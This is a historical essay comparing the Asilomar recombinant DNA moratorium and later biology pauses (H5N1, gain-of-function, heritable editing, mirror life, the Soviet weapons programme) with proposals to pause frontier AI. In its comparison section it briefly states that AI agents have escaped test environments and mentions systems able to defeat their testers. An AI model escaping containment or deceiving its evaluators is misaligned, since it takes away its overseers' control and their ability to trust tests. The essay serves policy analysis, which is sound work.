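The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The foreign scientists came from 15 countries. Five were from the Soviet Union, some with links to its weapons work.

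Nobody from China attended the Asilomar conference. This mattered little at the time because, by Fredrickson's account, the field was concentrated in the United States and Europe. A conference on frontier AI would need to include China.

Berg chose the final guest list, which was weighted toward molecular biologists and included neither Pollack nor Mertz. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute regretted the absence of ecologists with a global view, and Anderson thought that too few participants had handled dangerous germs. When Anderson asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

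Some participants thought the proposed rules went too far. On the second day Watson called for an end to the moratorium without the categorical restrictions that one panel wanted. Singer immediately asked Watson, who had signed the letter, what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, feared that the panel's recommendations would become legislation. Lewis wanted more caution. The rest of his panel thought that most work with animal viruses could resume under existing safety guidelines, but he wanted researchers to wait for safer carriers.

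The third evening's session on the law seems to have changed the mood. Alexander Capron, a law professor, said that the public would insist on a say through government. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and described the lawsuits that might follow an accident. He added that the secretary of labor might even have final authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". Much of the agreement the next morning may therefore have come from fear of outside regulation rather than a shared view of the risk.

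The organising committee had worked through the night on a draft statement and had until noon to get it approved. Brenner forced an early vote on whether work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and Berg recorded overwhelming support. The participants then argued over the details until the lunch bell rang. Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, and Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

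Observers counted four or five hands against. Accounts name Watson, Lederberg, Cohen, Kourilsky and Waclaw Szybalski, a geneticist from Wisconsin. The organisers called the acceptance "nearly unanimous", but people were less convinced than the vote suggests. Anderson voted in favour because he had not had time to consider everything and could not be completely negative.

The moratorium was over for most experiments. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, which began the work that led to the 1976 guidelines. The organisers had also drafted a section on monitoring compliance, but the conference did not discuss it. They left it out of the final statement and attached an outline of it to their report.

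### Matching an experiment to its containment

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) based the rules on two kinds of barrier. Physical containment uses equipment such as safety cabinets and air filters to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria, and plasmids or viruses that can grow only in particular hosts, so that anything that escapes is unlikely to survive or spread.

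The effects of the two barriers multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flask holds a trillion bacteria and one in a billion escapes, so 1,000 get out. If only one in 100 million of those can survive outside, the laboratory should expect one survivor for every 100,000 flasks.

The statement set four levels of containment, each adding to the one before:

| Level | Main physical precautions | Bacteria and carrier DNA |
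|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No mouth pipetting, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work likely to create aerosols | Existing types, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lower air pressure inside than outside | Types with much less ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
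| High | Air locks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested types whose growth can be confined to the laboratory |

Mertz's original plan to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* shows how a researcher would use the rules.

A researcher planning a small SV40 experiment would first check the list of experiments that nobody should do yet. Her experiment would not be on the list, which covered DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, genes for toxins, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

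Next, she would look up the source of the DNA. For animal viruses, the statement required a moderate-risk laboratory, with gloves, safety cabinets and a room with low air pressure. It also required bacteria and carriers shown to have little ability to grow outside the laboratory.

There was an exception if she needed only part of the virus. She could purify a segment, show that it came from a region that did not make cells cancerous, and put it into an existing plasmid in the same kind of laboratory. Once safer bacteria and plasmids existed, she could move that work to a low-risk laboratory.

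She would have to wait to use the whole virus. Biologists at Asilomar had sketched designs for safer carriers, including a weakened virus, but the special strains of *E. coli* were still being developed in early 1975. The experiment that had alarmed Pollack in 1971 therefore remained off limits until somebody had built and tested those bacteria.

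## How the moratorium turned into rules, and what historians dispute about it

After Asilomar, restraint depended on scientists' goodwill and the NIH's interim rules. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in July 1975, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976, about a year after the meeting, the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". Critics in several towns were threatening to ban the research themselves. Fredrickson issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

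The guidelines lasted into the 1980s in weaker and weaker forms. They were a harder test of restraint than the seven-month moratorium because scientists had years to cheat and some eventually stood to get rich.

### Rules with grant money behind them

The guidelines of 23 June 1976 kept Asilomar's basic scheme of banning some experiments and requiring containment for others. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the four levels of physical containment were now named P-1 to P-4, with P-1 for work such as putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli* and P-4 for work with animal tumour viruses. One of the first P-4 laboratories was a white trailer behind a barbed-wire fence.

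The guidelines were not law, and they mostly used "should" rather than "shall". But a scientist who ignored them risked losing grants from the NIH or the National Science Foundation. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, gives this risk as a main reason scientists complied in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Other federal research agencies adopted the same rules that autumn.

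The NIH made a serious mistake by leaving out any procedure for changing the guidelines. They needed revision within six months but barely changed for two and a half years, while officials held hearings, wrote an environmental impact statement and fought two lawsuits. Scientists were particularly irritated at having to get NIH approval for every change to a project already under way. They were partly to blame for this requirement, because they had not wanted committees at their own universities second-guessing their experiments.

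### Companies and the city of Cambridge

Private companies took no NIH grants for this work, so nothing obliged them to follow the guidelines, but they apparently did. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written for MIRI, Grace (2015) reports that companies complied more rigorously than most universities, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. Irving Johnson, who ran research at the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that his organisation had also halted work until after Asilomar. Around 1980, Lilly and Genentech voluntarily sent the NIH committee their plans for large-scale production.

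This evidence is weaker than the evidence about universities. No one inspected the companies, and they had more reason than academics to keep their methods secret. The rules were also loosening just as commercial production began, so they became easier and easier to obey.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, dealt with the gap by passing its own law. Harvard wanted to build a P-3 laboratory, and some of its biologists objected. The city council held a hearing the day the NIH issued its guidelines. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of scientists breeding "Frankensteins" at Harvard and MIT, according to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*. In July the council called for a three-month moratorium on work at the P-3 and P-4 levels, which it later extended by three months.

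The city then asked eight residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to decide what to do next. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, the owner of a heating-oil business, a structural engineer and a doctor. None of the eight did recombinant DNA research. They questioned scientists on both sides for months, and in January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council agreed in February, and its ordinance covered every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

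Cambridge's moratorium ended cleanly because the city gave a small group a narrow question and little time to answer it. The review board only had to decide whether one kind of laboratory could operate safely in one city. The parties to an AI halt would have to agree on much more, but the episode is evidence against the idea that ordinary people cannot judge a technical risk.

### Twelve bills and no law

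A federal committee concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all research in the country. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the field, some with heavy penalties. Cook-Deegan writes in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that in March 1977 most people involved thought a law was inevitable and disagreed only about its contents. At a forum in Washington that month, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" and waved a banner quoting Hitler until an angry biologist tore it up.

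No bill passed. Senator Edward Kennedy had introduced the administration's fairly mild version and then rewritten it radically, which alarmed scientists. They and their professional societies lobbied hard, and Congress lost interest over the next year and a half. Paul Berg later told Grace that the prospect of commercial products had ended the desire for a ban. Growing evidence of safety must have helped too. If Berg is right, a technology is best regulated before it has an industry to defend it, and frontier AI has had one for years.

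### The known breaches

The best-known breach happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In January 1977 the NIH committee approved a new plasmid called pBR322, but researchers could not use it until the NIH director had also certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval third-hand by telephone and apparently took it for permission. He used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene, and his colleague Peter Seeburg used it to clone the rat growth hormone gene.

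Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified. On 2 March he confirmed that he had cloned the gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department chair, William Rutter, talked to the NIH's deputy director. He then cloned the gene again with a different plasmid, certified in April. UCSF announced the cloning at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt. The NIH certified pBR322 in July, and it turned out to be safer than the plasmid Ullrich replaced it with.

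The journalist Nicholas Wade made the story public in *Science* on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly, since a Harvard group doing similar experiments was taking much longer. UCSF and the NIH investigated and took no further action. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case cast doubt on the investigations' findings. An appeals court later overturned the judge's ruling of misconduct, on the ground that the choice of plasmid did not affect the patent.

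The initial mistake was probably innocent. The delay in disclosing it is more worrying for anyone designing an AI agreement, because a senior official knew in March and the public did not learn of it for another six months. The NIH office that administered the rules admitted to being "desperately understaffed". Competition had given researchers reason to hurry and, later, to distrust each other.

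Cook-Deegan counts only one other real violation. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approvals he needed. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach a report of the investigation to relevant funding applications. In a third case, at Harvard, the NIH froze Charles Thomas's recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated what turned out to be only missing paperwork.

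Two violations in a busy field over several years is a good record, even if others went undetected. Cook-Deegan thinks there would have been more if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically dubious. He suggests that scientists will accept a temporary slowdown much more readily than a permanent limit. His point favours Amodei's proposal to pace development over MIRI's proposal to halt it, at least for voluntary compliance.

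### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

The NIH relaxed the rules mainly because specialists came to think that the standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli* K-12, could not cause an epidemic. The strain came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had been grown in laboratories ever since. In June 1977 experts on gut infections met biologists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and explained that adding a gene was unlikely to turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. Fredrickson later regretted that the people who wrote the guidelines had not consulted such experts earlier. A meeting of virologists at Ascot, England, in January 1978 was also reassuring.

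Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested Pollack's fear about gut bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes. Their team used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn hamsters but does not infect humans.

1. They joined polyoma DNA to plasmids, and also to a virus that infects bacteria, and grew the combinations in weakened *E. coli* K-12 inside a maximum-security laboratory.
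2. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others.
3. They later tested the mice for antibodies to polyoma, which would show that the virus had infected them.
4. For comparison, they injected other mice with polyoma itself, with its DNA alone, and with recombinant DNA that they had taken out of the bacteria.

Live bacteria carrying the plasmids did not infect the mice. When the team injected the recombinant DNA without the bacteria, some of it caused infection, especially when it contained two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. It was still far less infectious than the virus itself. The team published these results in *Science* in March 1979. That September, they reported in the same journal that some of their recombinant material had caused tumours in hamsters.

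Critics called the tests a publicity exercise. The historian Susan Wright found a transcript of a planning meeting at which scientists discussed using known disease germs. One of them thought this would be scientifically better but politically unwise, and another speaker called the issue "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist's account of Wright's findings wrongly adds that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal; *Science* printed the hamster results. But the transcript is good evidence that some of the planners cared about how the results would look.

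The polyoma experiment was still a fairly tough test of Pollack's scenario, because the virus infects mice so easily. It revealed much less about other hazards, such as bacteria that make toxins. Negative results in animals also can't rule out a small risk. If none of 100 mice becomes infected, the true chance of infection could still be as high as 3%, because at that risk all 100 would escape infection about one time in twenty. The large doses partly make up for this, since each mouse received far more bacteria than a careless scientist would be likely to swallow.

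People who opposed the research also tried to stop the safety test. In May 1977 a resident of Frederick, Maryland, where the laboratory was, sued to block the test, and a court refused to grant an injunction in March 1978. In a separate suit, the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked a court to halt all recombinant DNA research.

The polyoma results cannot have been the main reason for the first big relaxation, which the NIH had proposed in July 1978. They made the later ones easier to defend. The NIH relaxed the rules in several steps:

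- **2 January 1979:** the NIH exempted many experiments, greatly lowered the containment required for K-12, and finally set up a procedure for regular revision.
- **January 1980:** it allowed most K-12 experiments at the lowest physical level.
- **1981:** it exempted most K-12 experiments altogether.
- **April 1982:** it replaced the remaining outright bans with a requirement for special approval. Local committees were by then handling most of the oversight that was left.

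In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers went further, supporting proposals to abolish the NIH committee and make the rules entirely voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee, which turned to reviewing experiments that put new genes into patients.

### Berg, Watson and the critics

Berg considered Asilomar a success for self-government. He told Grace that scientists earned public trust by raising the alarm about their own work and accepting strict rules, and that this trust would have been hard to win if others had accused them. The record of compliance and the flexibility of the rules after 1979 support his view. But self-government did not last very long. The scientists' voluntary agreement was weakening by early 1976, and the rules that replaced it depended on federal money, while Congress threatened something worse.

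A less flattering reading is that biologists regulated themselves to avoid legislation and keep the public out. Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the participants at Asilomar defined the problem as a technical one for biomedical researchers to solve, and that this suited leading scientists and, later, industry. She points out that the scientific uncertainty never went away, so the evidence alone cannot explain why controls collapsed. Britain's advisory group included trade unionists representing laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy until 1978, when pressure to compete internationally brought the two back together.

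Wright is partly right about the motive. Many participants openly wanted to avoid outside regulation, and at the federal level they succeeded. The charge of excluding the public fits the conference much better than what followed, when outsiders gained a role, mostly by pushing for it. Fredrickson held a public hearing on the draft guidelines in February 1976, against the wishes of many scientists, and published more than 4,000 pages of documents. In late 1978 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, Joseph Califano, insisted that the NIH committee include more members from outside science.

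Other critics thought the agenda was too narrow. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of biological weapons and of the genetic engineering of humans. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued that the eventual uses of recombinant DNA were "probably the gravest threat", while the experts debated laboratory accidents. Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions.

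Both sides have a point. A meeting that tried to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering in four days would probably have agreed on nothing. But leaving out ethics and weapons resolved neither. Cline's experiment raised the ethical questions again within six years, and no one at Asilomar had a plan for a government that wanted the technology for weapons. An AI conference that covered accidents but not military use would have the same gap.

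James Watson, who had turned against the moratorium by the time of Asilomar, came to oppose any regulation of the research. Later experience has supported his view of the danger. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research, and by early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, complained that the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. Walters estimates that the episode set the research back by two or three years at most.

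But a good outcome does not prove that the precautions were foolish. Fredrickson argues that anyone judging Asilomar has to ignore what scientists learned afterwards. Grace leaves open whether the scientists should have known better in 1975. Watson's complaint is stronger against the years after Asilomar than against the moratorium. If more experts on infection had been invited to Asilomar, they could have explained much of what was said at Falmouth two years later.

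### How closely frontier AI resembles recombinant DNA

Grace wrote her case study to find out whether early work on AI safety looked hopeless by historical standards. She found that the risks from recombinant DNA and AI were both new, hard to assess and possibly too terrible to learn about by trial and error. They differed in two main ways. Leading biologists had raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers were rarely leading the efforts on AI risk in 2015. People could also already do the recombinant DNA experiments, while the AI risks seemed at least fifteen years away.

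Both differences have since shrunk. Prominent AI researchers and company heads now issue the warnings, and AI agents have broken out of test environments. The comparison is less encouraging on other points.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974–82 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | A small research field, spread over many universities | A few leading companies in the US and China, with followers behind them |
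| Main funder | The NIH, which could withhold grants | Investors and customers, with no single funder |
| Money at stake | Little in 1974, growing after 1976 | Many billions of dollars |
| Length of stop | Seven months, then rules that loosened over about seven years | Six weeks for Anthropic's delay; possibly decades for a halt |
| Safe testing | Possible on a small scale, in animals | Possible for current models, doubtful for much stronger ones |
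| Containment | Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria | Secure computers, but models can be copied and agents have escaped |
| Military value | Uncertain, and left off the agenda | High, and a main reason governments give for racing |

The small number of actors is the one feature that clearly favours an AI pause. A government could find the leading American AI companies more easily than the NIH could keep track of every university biologist. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, told Grace that biology's small field had helped scientists agree in 1975. He also expected fiercer competition and commercial pressure to make a voluntary agreement harder today. For AI, those pressures look more important than the small number of companies.

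AI's lack of a main funder matters more. The NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, so it could punish a scientist without a trial, an inspector or an act of Congress. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, and a government that controlled access to them could impose the same condition. But a biologist needed a new grant every few years, whereas an AI company can keep using the chips it already has.

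The deepest difference may be in testing. Pollack feared a particular route of infection, which Rowe and Martin could test on mice without endangering anyone else. AI companies can similarly test today's models for deception or hacking skill. But MIRI worries about a system capable enough to defeat its testers, and no one has found a comparably safe way to test for that. If tests on weaker models turn out to predict how stronger ones behave, AI rules could loosen step by step, as the NIH's did. Otherwise, AI has no equivalent of the evidence that ended the biologists' restrictions.

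Campaigners have already tried to repeat Asilomar for AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to the same conference centre for a meeting on beneficial AI. Bostrom spoke there about the links between controlling AI and governing it, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose founders took part, described the meeting as a sequel to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico (CSER, 2017). The meeting produced 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

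The 2017 meeting was also held at Asilomar, but it lacked most of what had made the original work. In 1975 the biologists had already stopped their experiments, so they had to agree on something before they could restart. They agreed on specific rules for specific experiments, and a funder adopted those rules the next day. The AI researchers had not stopped any work, and no funder was ready to enforce their principles. When the institute called for a pause six years later, the companies were already competing to release products.

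Biologists have begun to move beyond the 1975 model. They returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for its fiftieth anniversary, this time with biological weapons on the agenda. Marken, who helped run one of the meeting's five themes, writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the original conference had basically equated physical containment with safety. That no longer works for organisms that people intend to release, such as modified crops or microbes that clean up pollution. AI companies have the same difficulty with nearly everything they make, because they build models for millions of people to use, and nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights.

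## Later moratoria in biology and the Soviet breach of the weapons ban

Biologists have stopped or restricted dangerous work several times since Asilomar, and people have broken or avoided these restraints in different ways. A lone violator can break a rule without a government's backing, a state that never accepted the rule can carry on openly, and a state that did accept it can break it in secret. An AI pause would have to deal with all three, and a remedy for one may not work against another.

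### Sixty days that lasted a year

In 2011 two laboratories made flu viruses that carried a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu and could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. That December the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions, without details that would help someone repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

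On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would make no H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals. They would also stop experiments with live viruses that already did, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* noted that Paul Keim, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, had promoted the idea with them.

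A month later, a World Health Organization meeting recommended that the pause continue until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed. By October both papers were in print. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some wild H5N1 viruses already had some of the same mutations, so health officials needed to know how close the rest were. They thought it unreasonable to wait for every country to decide.

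Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) ended the pause on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, with the letter *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They told scientists to resume only where their governments had approved the work. Researchers in the United States, and those abroad with US funding, had to keep waiting. A slow government could therefore hold up its own scientists but nobody else's, whereas under MIRI's draft treaty either the United States or China could hold up every country.

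Nobody has reported a breach of the pause. The researchers kept to it for six times as long as they had promised, which is encouraging, but it was fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories could do this work, and many of the people who ran them had signed. The two leading teams had also finished the experiments that caused the alarm, so the pause held them back less than it did anyone hoping to catch up.

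### When the government stops paying

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and the alarming kind makes a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* attributed the decision to a series of safety incidents at government laboratories. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had accidentally exposed dozens of its staff to possibly live anthrax, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

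Officials also asked researchers to stop work already under way, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which it did in December 2017. *The New York Times* reported that month that the pause had at first stopped 21 projects and that the NIH had later let ten of them continue.

It was hard to decide which experiments the pause covered. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether its plan to combine parts of different viruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued it did not. The NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report at once if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had been late to report an experiment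 in which a hybrid made mice sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses in that experiment were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic. But the NIH had relied on EcoHealth to interpret its own work on another continent and to report any bad results.

President Trump ordered a second stop on 5 May 2025. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House 120 days to revise or replace the existing rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. That September, Reason (2025) complained that the deadline had passed with no new policy and with signs that the NIH was still funding risky work. The U.S. Government published the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*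 (2026), 441 days after the order.

It bans federal money for research on any biological agent that could seriously harm society by producing one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, or bringing back an extinct pathogen. An independent board will review borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that the rules do not apply. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

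The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies issue their guidance and set up the reviews. The guidance was due in mid-November 2026, but universities have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees, so some projects may wait until then or longer. In September, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reported that 40 projects had been on hold since 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is a poor fit for a rule aimed at catastrophes.

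Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The same complaints could apply to the Sanders–Casar bill, which also defines what it forbids by what a system "could lead to". Its pause, like those in biology, would end when officials had finished an administrative task. In biology, that took over three years after the 2014 pause began and has taken 19 months so far this time.

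Neither funding pause applied to laboratories funded from other sources. The 2026 policy leaves privately funded experiments legal, although an institution that also takes federal life-science grants has to report them every year. A private company doing this work would have no reason to hide it, because it would be outside the rule, like a state that had declined to sign a treaty.

### He Jiankui and the edited twins

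In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, so he used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus usually uses to enter cells. Edits to an embryo are heritable, unlike edits to a patient's blood cells, so any mistakes can pass to the person's descendants.

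He Jiankui's plan violated Chinese guidelines from 2003, which forbade starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 had also said that heritable editing would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a Shenzhen court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

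A reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, not an inspector, found the experiment through He's entry in a register of clinical trials. The story came out just before a second summit, in Hong Kong, where He was due to speak. He had videos ready to release. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had made them public. A lone violator who wants fame will eventually reveal what he has done, though in this case the experiment became public only after the children were born.

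In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium. They included Paul Berg, whose own letter had appeared 45 years earlier. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) suggested that no country allow the practice for perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years and established that its own society broadly agreed.

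Governments never adopted the moratorium as a global agreement, but most of those with relevant rules had something stricter. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) covers the policies of 96 countries, of which 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. China made heritable editing a crime in 2021. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead.

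He Jiankui's breach therefore strengthened the rule against heritable gene editing. His government had no stake in his success and was embarrassed by his experiment. His rivals had nothing to gain by copying him, because parents who want a healthy child can usually choose among unedited embryos. Restraint may be harder to maintain if editing becomes safe and profitable. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for another ten years of it.

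### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things use only left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and only right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In theory it would work like an ordinary bacterium, but immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria might fail to recognise it, because they identify their targets largely by shape.

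In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and should not be made. They thought making one could be possible in 10 to 30 years, and some of them had spent years working towards it. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, recalls that the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million for a project to build mirror cells as recently as 2019, and that Chinese and European funders had supported related work.

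As far as anyone knows, work aimed at mirror bacteria has stopped. Two of the 38, writing for Think Global Health in 2025, knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal. After the Asilomar anniversary meeting, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but in February 2026 Ireland found no sign of one. The strongest rule so far may be a footnote to the July 2026 US policy, which adds mirror organisms to the research that federal agencies may not fund.

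Scientists disagree about how early to stop work towards mirror cells. Every cell needs ribosomes, the structures that read genetic instructions and assemble proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins much easier to produce, and some of these could be good drugs because the body is slow to break them down. But it would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus in *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"* that regulators shouldn't draw the line just before disaster, because then even a small violation would be dangerous. MIRI sets its compute ceiling well below today's models for much the same reason.

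A few scientists doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and was unlikely to survive well. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Researchers can test both of Perrin's points with isolated mirror molecules, without making anything that reproduces.

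Mirror life is about as easy a case for restraint as there could be. It is at least a decade away, no industry depends on it, and nearly all the benefits come from mirror molecules rather than mirror organisms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasted it with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Frontier AI is much more like nuclear weapons in this respect, and it also earns money. Scientists and governments have not agreed on a formal moratorium on mirror life in two years, so an AI treaty will probably take much longer, though some of the delay may be because mirror life is not urgent.

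*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sets out how a government that accepts the warning should treat its rivals. It advises the United States to approach China first, avoid secrecy, and promise never to make mirror life even if it suspects that somebody else is doing so, because matching a rival would only add a second source of the same catastrophe. The advice also applies to AI if MIRI is right that no builder could control a superintelligence. But the Trump administration seems to think the first builder could control it, and on that view the same promise would mean letting a rival win.

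### A treaty without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It entered into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar, with the Soviet Union among its founding members. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought them of little military use, so the negotiators may have expected few countries to cheat.

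The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme as it joined the weapons ban. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership in the early 1970s that the West was ahead in molecular biology and that the new genetic methods could produce better weapons. His field stood to gain a great deal of money, and Soviet genetics was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose theories Stalin had imposed on it.

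A secret decree followed in about 1973, and by 1974 the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat to do much of the weapons work. Biopreparat looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and did make vaccines and drugs. This was good cover, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The military also kept its own laboratories.

The programme aimed, among other things, to make the bacteria that cause plague, anthrax and tularaemia resistant to antibiotics. Experiments like these were in the first category that Berg and his colleagues, in July 1974, asked the world's scientists to defer. Biopreparat probably did not break that moratorium, since its main laboratories barely existed before the moratorium ended. But while Western biologists were arguing about air locks and weakened *E. coli*, Soviet scientists were building laboratories to make dangerous bacteria.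 At least some of them knew about the debate, because some Soviet guests at Asilomar had links to the weapons work.

Most of the numbers come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), written with Stephen Handelman, he said that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites, and the whole weapons programme about 60,000. He had also run a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that he said could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days if war threatened. Defectors sometimes exaggerate, but independent Kazakhstan later let American experts into Stepnogorsk, where they saw ten four-storey fermenters, so the scale of that site at least is well established.

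### How the secret came out

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. It killed at least 66. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, and said so publicly in 1980, but could not prove it.

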